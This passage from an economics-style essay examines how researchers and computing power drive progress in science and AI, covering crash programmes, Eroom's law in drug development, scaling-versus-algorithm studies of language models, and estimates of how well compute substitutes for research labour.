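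Extra researchers can sometimes contribute more than the existing ones, because they know different things. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and then offered to outsiders for a prize. Outsiders solved about 30 per cent of them, and were more likely to succeed when their expertise was further from the problem's field. Another chemist with the same training as a company's existing chemists might have added nothing. λ therefore depends partly on whom a laboratory hires, which a single value for all recruits does not show.

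### What crash programmes could speed up

Crash programmes come closer to testing λ than ordinary growth does, because effort jumps suddenly. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. British regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years.

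Much of the money went on running steps in parallel that companies normally take in sequence. The American government backed several vaccine candidates based on different technologies, and paid manufacturers to produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. If each candidate has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, five candidates give a 67 per cent chance of at least one vaccine, and ten give 89 per cent. The second five cost as much as the first five and add far less, but they may well be worth it when thousands of people are dying every day.

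Money could also shorten some of the waiting. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease, and Pfizer reached that number sooner by enrolling more than 40,000 people. But the two doses still had to be three weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second.

The eleven months also leave out most of the research. In 2005, Karikó and Weissman published a crucial method for making messenger RNA usable in medicine, and other scientists learned how to stabilise the relevant viral protein while working on an earlier coronavirus. In the idea production function, the vaccine makers started with a large stock of knowledge, so comparing their eleven months with the four years for mumps doesn't give a clean estimate of λ.

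The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked in much the same way. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the American army tested a bomb in July 1945. The project's leaders didn't know which method of producing the nuclear material would work, so they built plants for several at once. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, but far fewer were scientists. Most were building or running the plants, which accounted for more than 80 per cent of the roughly $2 billion cost.

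Governments tend to launch such programmes when success already looks possible, and people remember the ones that worked. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Forty years and billions of dollars later, regulators had not approved one. Researchers could not solve the problem by running the usual steps in parallel, because nobody knew how to make a vaccine that protected people against such a variable virus. More money and people can speed up development a great deal once the main scientific question has been answered, but they are much less reliable at producing that answer by a given date.

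### When headcount is the binding limit

Adding researchers helps most when a field has many separate problems and enough equipment for everyone. New fields are often like this, because they have more obvious things to try than people trained to try them. Adding people helps least on a single project that is nearly due, or where everyone is waiting for the same result.

Adding researchers also helps less if the equipment stays fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, which Davidson and Houlden also use, with equal powers for researchers and equipment and a λ of 0.5, doubling only the researchers speeds up progress by 19 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the equipment doubles too. Ten times as many researchers make progress 1.8 times as fast. The same would be true of automated researchers, who may also reach a limit on how much work can be done in parallel.

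In Jones's model, the growth rate of technology over several decades depends on whether research effort keeps growing. If American research effort had stopped growing in 2014, the model implies that this rate would have halved in about 19 years with a λ of 1, or 39 years with a λ of 0.5. Countries have so far kept effort growing mainly by putting a larger share of their people into research, and that share can't rise indefinitely.

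A company can tell whether it is short of researchers by looking at what delays its experiments. It is short of them if its chips sit idle because nobody has had time to study last week's results, but not if well-planned experiments wait weeks because the chips are busy.

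## What computing power has added to other sciences and engineering

NOAA, the American government's weather agency, shrank from nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 to about 11,000 in 2015, but its forecasts kept improving, largely because it kept buying faster computers. If other sciences could do the same, a shortage of trained people would matter much less. Drug companies have also spent heavily on equipment, including machines that test chemicals and read DNA at a tiny fraction of the old cost, yet each new drug became far more expensive to develop over the same decades.

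### Five fields measured by the computing they used

Most studies of computers and productivity count the dollars that firms spend on them, which is a poor guide when a dollar buys more computing every year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the computing itself. For chess they counted the positions a program could examine per second, and for weather they used the capacity of NOAA's whole computer system. They then compared compute with performance in five fields:

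| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation "explained" by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go programs | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| NOAA forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error in predicted temperature | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Predicting protein structures | Similarity to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
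| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | Success rate, after removing the trend over time | 43 percentage points | 85% |

In every row, multiplying the compute by a given factor produces a fixed gain. A forecaster who goes from 10 computers to 100 gains as much accuracy as one who goes from 100 to 1,000, although the first adds 90 machines and the second adds 900. Reducing the error by one degree takes about a thousand times the compute. The paper describes this pattern as needing exponential increases in compute for linear improvements.

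In chess, the possibilities multiply with each move a program looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, the program has to consider 10,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height produces eight times as many blocks. Forecasters would like blocks one kilometre wide, with more detail about what happens inside them, which would take about 2,000 times as much compute. By the paper's estimate, that would reduce the error by about 1.1 degrees.

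NOAA's forecasts improved steadily because its compute grew by about 50 per cent a year, or tenfold about every six years. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Much of the growth in compute was affordable because chips got cheaper. If they stopped getting cheaper, reducing the error by each further third of a degree would require a computer costing ten times as much as the last.

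How severe these diminishing returns look depends partly on the scale. A chess program with a 242-point Elo advantage can expect to score about 80 per cent against its opponent, or odds of four to one. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds by four, which looks much less like diminishing returns. Tadepalli's point that technology has no natural unit applies here too. Degrees are more useful than Elo points because a farmer worried about frost cares directly about temperature.

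### How much of the credit belongs to compute

The table's last column probably overstates compute's contribution. "Explained" here only means that compute and performance rose together, and algorithms were improving over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997. The estimate is hard to reconcile with attributing 88 per cent of the improvement to compute.

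The paper also compares changes between one observation and the next, which removes any shared long-term trend. On this test, the gain in chess falls from 242 points to 93, and compute explains only 3 per cent of the variation. In weather, only the three-day forecast still shows a clear effect. The test can miss delayed gains, since programmers may take years to make good use of a new machine. More direct evidence comes from NOAA, whose engineers can take a calculation that has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. More compute improves forecasts, but its share of the total improvement is uncertain.

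Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure prediction and found usable figures on compute for only five models. They also looked at Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, where researchers had increased the compute while keeping the method the same. Ten times the compute improved predictions for the hardest proteins by at most 3 per cent. Much of the 6.7-point gain in the table must therefore have come from better methods. The best of the five models, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, was also trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades.

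The figure for BP is the weakest. The company's compute rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would add almost 230 points to its success rate. The paper offsets this with an estimate that drilling got harder by 14 points a year as companies used up the easy sites. Because these two large estimates mostly cancel out, neither is very informative on its own.

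Oil exploration offers a simpler and more convincing comparison. Companies map the rock underground by sending shock waves through it, and a three-dimensional map takes far more computing than a two-dimensional one. About 70 per cent of wells succeed with the three-dimensional method, against 30 to 35 per cent without it. To get ten successful wells, a company has to drill about 29 at a 35 per cent success rate, but only about 14 at 70 per cent. The extra computing doesn't make each well faster or less expensive to drill, but the company needs about half as many.

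### Why cheaper screening did not make drugs cheaper

Drug companies used much of their new equipment to run more tests. According to Medical Xpress' *Drug development crisis linked to bad technology choices, experts argue* (2016), the technologies that people consider important to drug research became hundreds, thousands or even billions of times cheaper. But *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three other colleagues had named this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. By their count, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years.

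One reason the equipment didn't help more is that laboratory screening is only part of the cost of developing a drug. Even free screening would not make a clinical trial shorter. This explains why costs didn't fall, but not why they rose so much.

Scannell and Bosley argue that companies paid too little attention to how well their tests predict a drug's effects in patients. They measure this "predictive validity" as the correlation between a drug candidate's test result and its benefit to patients, where 1 means the test is perfect and 0 means it is useless.

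A simplified version of their calculation shows that a slightly better test can help about as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and takes the highest scorer forward, and the test has a correlation of 0.5 with real benefit. If test scores and real benefit are both normally distributed, the chosen compound will on average be 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical one. Testing 10,000 compounds raises that to 1.93. Testing the original 1,000 with a test that has a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 1.94.

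A drop in the correlation can also outweigh the gain from testing more compounds. If the laboratory tests 10,000 compounds but the correlation drops to 0.4, the result is 1.54, worse than where it started. Scannell and Bosley's own model, which represents a search for rare successes among many failures, is even more sensitive to predictive validity. A small change in predictive validity can outweigh ten or even a hundred times as many experiments.

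Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests may have got worse because companies have less reason to keep working on a disease once a test that predicts well has led to a good treatment. Companies then move on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where results in animals have been a poor guide to results in people. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that researchers became too keen on molecular tests, which are quick to run but leave out much of what happens in a patient.

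This hypothesis is hard to check, because nobody knows how well a test predicts until many of the drugs it selected have succeeded or failed in patients. Regulators also ask for more evidence than they did in 1950, and a new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones already available. Both would raise costs even if the tests were as good as ever. But drugs are more likely to fail in clinical development now than in the 1970s, which is not what one would expect if cheap screening had been finding better candidates, though the diseases may also be harder to treat.

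The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell and another group of colleagues reported in 2020 that the number of new drugs per dollar had started to rise, and American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, up from 21 in 2010. Companies now often use genetic evidence to decide which proteins to target. If that is why more drugs succeed, the recovery fits the argument about better prediction. But companies have also moved towards rare diseases, for which regulators often accept smaller trials, so the recovery doesn't show whether that argument is right.

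### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI now makes it easy to produce hypotheses as well as to screen compounds. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent that it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

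A backlog of untested ideas can grow even if testing doesn't slow down, because AI adds ideas faster than before. As with experiments on scarce chips, a laboratory that can't run more tests will make more discoveries only if it gets better at choosing which ideas to test.

The survey recruited scientists from online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI, and it did not examine whether the hypotheses waiting to be tested were any good. But its results fit with how scientists use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and help with those tasks does not speed up slow experimental steps such as growing cells.

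AI may also help researchers choose which drugs to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two, and the company's Co-Scientist system, which proposes and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to prove anything, and the example comes from the company that makes the system. If the result held up more widely, each expensive test would be more likely to succeed, which is the kind of improvement Scannell and Bosley argue for.

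Someone also has to check what the AI produces. Among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that a mathematician can read a proof or have a computer verify it, but in physical fields checking a prediction means doing the experiment.

### Where a calculation can settle the question

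Compute helps most where researchers can check a result by calculation, and least where every test depends on a slow physical process. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws this contrast. In mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, checking a candidate takes very little time or money, so AI agents now generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

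Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimates how much the slow steps limit progress. In his model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly substitute for one another. If machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If computers do half of the machines' work, and microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment do the rest, infinitely productive computers would speed it up by a factor of 1.44. These figures are rough because the evidence on how far one task can substitute for another comes from teams of people rather than from machines. It is easier to accept the general point that slow steps limit the gains from faster computing. Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist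 a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Weather forecasting shows that physical tests need not be an obstacle if they are quick and cheap. Forecasters can check their predictions within days, using thermometers that are already in place, whereas a company testing a new drug has to pay for each result and wait longer for it. Decades of weather records have also been used to train AI systems. One of them, Aardvark Weather, replaced the whole chain of calculations in a conventional forecast, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The same report finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science have tended to come in fields with plenty of well-organised data. AlphaFold 2 also had such data.

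Automated laboratories could reduce the number of people needed for experiments and run more of them at once. For now they are expensive to build and suit only some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots also can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner or show in a month whether a drug is safe to take for two years.

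Equipment has therefore eased the limit set by people much more in some fields than in others. In drug research, Scannell and Bosley think the main constraint may be how quickly researchers can create tests that predict well, and faster screening machines do little to speed that up. AI research is closer to chess or weather forecasting, because most of its experiments are calculations.

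## How much AI progress comes from compute

The claim that most AI progress comes from computing power can mean that a model gets better when its developer trains it with more compute, or that researchers with more compute find better methods sooner because they can run more and larger experiments. Evidence for one of these does little to support the other, because a company could owe nearly all its progress to bigger training runs even if its experiments had achieved very little.

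### What the best models owe to larger training runs

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the first claim. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. They then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed:

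log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. The 0.79 means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would take a model from 30 per cent of answers right to 49 per cent. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others on average. The remainder is specific to a single model.

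The same equation can convert improvements in methods into an equivalent amount of compute. After adjusting for compute and developer, models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first third. Since ten times the compute adds 0.79, the earlier models would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to do as well. By the same conversion, the most efficient developers got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

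These factors are large, but the compute behind the top-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues break down the gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
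| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

By this calculation, compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain, but GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size. Mertens and colleagues also break down each top model's score, instead of the gain between the two models. Compute's share then rises from 77 per cent for Llama 2 to 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, and they conclude from this that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

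Compute matters much less for the other models. Across all 809 models, it explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and compute, period and developer together leave 47 per cent unexplained. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. This saving matters most to companies trying to catch up cheaply.

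### How secure the frontier figure is

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. Even 100,000 H100s running at peak speed for 165 days would have performed only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. At a third of peak speed, 70,000 would have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ in four months. If a tenfold increase in compute is still worth 0.79, compute would then account for about three-quarters of the gain over Llama 2, and the paper's main conclusion would still hold.

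Another correction, to the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, weakens the result more. To check their result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute they had taken from that outside source. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a score of 73.2 per cent. They calculate compute as six times a model's parameters times the amount of text it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. The paper's compute figure matches the larger number, which makes it about 18 times too high. With the smaller number, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the extra compute explains about a quarter of the gain in log-odds.

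The estimated effect of compute also depends on which models the regression includes. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and shared progress has the same effect as increasing compute about 50-fold, instead of 7.5-fold. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few models, but they suggest that better methods play a larger role among big models.

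Some of a company's apparent special skill comes from compute that the formula leaves out. Microsoft, one of the most efficient developers by this measure, trained its Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron, the small model at the end of the 50-fold saving, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, but the formula counts only the compute for the small model.

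The data also stop just as developers were changing how they improved their models. Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't record how much compute this takes. Including the ten they had would have lowered their estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale, though scale would still have been the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its previous major model, GPT-4.5. Larger training runs were probably the main reason the best models improved up to early 2025, but the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is too precise and may not describe progress since then.

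### Methods that are worth more with more compute

The 7.5-fold estimate for shared progress assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Other researchers in Neil Thompson's group at MIT have found evidence against this assumption.

They began with an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Such estimates are very uncertain. Those that Epoch AI collected have error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Still, almost all suggest rapid progress, and it isn't obvious which inventions could have produced a 22,000-fold gain.

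In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those inventions with ablation experiments. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change to a new type of network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 given by multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

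Their explanation is that some methods save a larger proportion of compute as models grow. The most important case is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text in order and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look directly at every earlier word in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of small sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell with compute *C* according to

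avoidable loss = A × C^(−α)

where α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To reduce its avoidable loss by a tenth, an LSTM therefore needs about 4.8 times the compute, while a Transformer needs only 3.1 times. Every further reduction by a tenth widens the gap between them by about 55 per cent. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of 2017's models, the gap would have been about 77-fold.

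A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore have moved further and further ahead of LSTMs. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that a common way of measuring algorithmic progress would count this as continuous improvement, even if nobody had invented anything after the switch.

The other method of this kind is a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With 100 times the compute, a developer would make the model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that increasing both about equally worked better, by roughly ten times each in this example. Their rule is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained. Following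 the earlier rule wasted little compute in small models and much more in large ones.

At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer and 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule. All the improvements that don't depend on scale together contribute a factor of only 2.6. The product is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the explained progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. For a very small model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, better methods would have provided only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from a decade of Moore's law.

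### How far the small experiments can be stretched

These large factors are extrapolations. The largest LSTMs in the experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figures are for models that used about 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI objects that a pattern in small models may not hold at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. In both cases the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for most of the gain.

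The study may also underestimate how many methods depend on scale. It treats "mixture of experts", the design that lets DeepSeek-V3 use only some of its parameters at a time, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The size of the gain is unclear, because one paper estimates it at sevenfold and the other at twentyfold, and the higher estimate is for the smaller amount of compute. Some methods help less as compute grows. Filtering out poor training text helps small models, but one study that Forethought cites found that with enough compute, not filtering at all works better.

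Better data is the main rival explanation. Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of the measured progress, because developers now train on carefully selected text and on material written by other models. Epoch also notes that models kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, so their results can't rule this out.

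OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with a small model called nanochat for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, more efficient use of the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, but they illustrate how progress could be rapid without thousands of clever inventions.

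### What developers spend on finding methods

If a method's value depends on scale, researchers may need large experiments to discover which methods are worth using. Byrnes suggests this is partly why the Chinchilla correction took two years. Finding it required many expensive training runs, and the mistake it fixed did little harm until models were very large. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

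Companies act as though experiments matter. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. They found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts, about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, although the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. The rest of the money went on generating training data as well as on experiments. Still, both companies spent far more on finding out what worked than on their final runs, even though they could learn from OpenAI's published and leaked results.

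A French laboratory, Kyutai, has allowed a closer look. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed its logs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Apart from the language model underneath, building Moshi took 3,534 training runs over nine months:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Designing the model and tuning its settings | 71% |
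| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Tests of individual design choices, and safety checks | 11% |
| Training the final models | under 4% |

The ratio of total compute to the compute used in the final run depended on how new the work was. It was about 6.5 for the underlying language model, which followed a familiar design, and about 40 for the main speech model, which had few precedents. A few big experiments, making up 13 per cent of the runs, used nearly 89 per cent of the compute.

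These figures show what developers spend, but not how much they would have discovered with less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they needed so much. It lists 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight much older chips.

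But Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and usually the later work showing that a method still helped in large models. A laboratory could have tested many of the 36 successful ideas with little compute, but none knew in advance which ideas would succeed. The compute used in these papers has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, more than Llama 2 70B took to train.

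Compute and good judgement can partly substitute for each other in research. As Forethought argues, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers with enough compute would need little judgement to notice that it was better. In a small experiment, carefully adjusting the LSTM might have hidden the difference. Compute therefore plausibly speeds up the discovery of better methods, but nobody has measured by how much. Doing so would require comparing similar teams with different amounts of compute.

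### Dividing the credit between people and compute

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* takes a longer view and puts much more weight on people. Its authors, Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk, combine compute *K* and the number of researchers *L* in a Cobb-Douglas formula:

AI research output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

With these exponents, ten times the compute raises output by a factor of 1.6, and ten times the researchers raises it by a factor of 6.3. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the share of income that American research organisations pay to their employees, about 80 per cent, rather than fitting them to the history of AI. The resulting formula matches papers, patents, chess ratings and other measures reasonably well over five decades.

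This test is weaker than it sounds. All the series grow fairly steadily, so many other formulas would fit too. The paper also assumes that AI has always received the same fraction of the country's computing power, although it cites signs that the fraction has risen sharply.

The 80 per cent share no longer describes the leading AI companies. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $2.7 billion on serving customers and $4.1 billion on research and development compute. Excluding the cost of serving customers, research and development compute was nearly 60 per cent of spending. Douglas and Verstyuk's method would therefore give compute an exponent of about 0.6 at Anthropic instead of 0.2, or higher if sales and administration were also excluded.

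A more basic problem with dividing the credit is that people chose the methods that made compute so useful. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a developer using LSTMs would have to multiply compute by about 136,000 to get the same proportional fall in avoidable loss that a Transformer gets when compute is multiplied by 5,000. The regression of Mertens and colleagues covers years when nearly every developer already used Transformers, so it attributes the benefit of larger training runs to compute. The gain would have been much smaller if either the Transformer or the larger runs had been missing, so it can't all be credited to one of them.

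Even a correct division of the credit would not show what an extra researcher would add, because that division depends on how much each input grew. Suppose that Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents are right, and that a laboratory's compute grows 5,000-fold while its staff doubles. Compute then accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in research output on a logarithmic scale. Yet after that growth, 1 per cent more staff would still add four times as much output as 1 per cent more compute.

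The 41-fold spread among models from the same company may be a better clue to the value of good researchers. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a 41-fold difference equals more than two and a half years of growth. Better judgement couldn't capture all of it, since some of the spread comes from luck, from errors in the compute estimates, and from models that score badly on a general exam because their developers built them for something else. But if better choices could reliably deliver even a fourfold gain, they would be worth as much to a developer as a year's growth in training compute.

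## Whether compute can replace researchers

A laboratory that can't hire enough researchers can buy more chips so its researchers can try more ideas. If it can't get enough chips, it can hire more researchers to plan each experiment more carefully. How well either approach works depends on how easily compute and research labour replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution and write as σ (sigma).

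### A formula that leaves the answer open

The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes σ at 1. To allow for other values, economists use the constant-elasticity formula:

R = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As before, *R*, *K* and *L* are research effort, experiment compute and research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits what the laboratory can do. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas.

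Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, with equal weights, and then increases its labour 100-fold without buying any chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), which is 1.98. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², which is 30.25. Other values give the following results:

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
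|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

If compute and researchers are complements, adding researchers without more compute can raise research effort only up to a limit. But σ hardly matters when labour only doubles, because research effort rises by 33 to 46 per cent in every row. This makes σ hard to measure, since most data come from fairly small changes. The people who argue about σ want to know what would happen if AI systems multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

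The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an Epoch AI article, estimates these weights from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute's share of the two is 59 per cent, or about 75 per cent after adjustments such as counting only research staff and including their equity. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, a hundred times the labour multiplies research effort by 4.6, compared with 10 if the weights are equal.

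### What four AI companies did when prices changed

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so they looked at how the companies responded to prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. How far it goes depends on σ:

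ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use 1.4 times as much compute per employee if its σ is 0.5, and four times as much if its σ is 2. The slope of the relationship between prices and quantities is therefore an estimate of σ. The regression gives each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

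Whitfill and Wu took each company's headcount from PitchBook, a business database, and its training compute from Epoch AI. They priced compute at the rates cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using. Their best wage data came from the published financial accounts of DeepMind and, for 2016 to 2018, OpenAI. They filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

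The slope was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute triples relative to its spending on staff.

But an experiment that taught researchers something useful in 2016 may be far too small to teach them much about today's models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second formula, in which the input is not compute but the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

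near-frontier experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000. With this formula, the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing unless the company also ran more near-frontier experiments.

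### Why the same data give opposite answers

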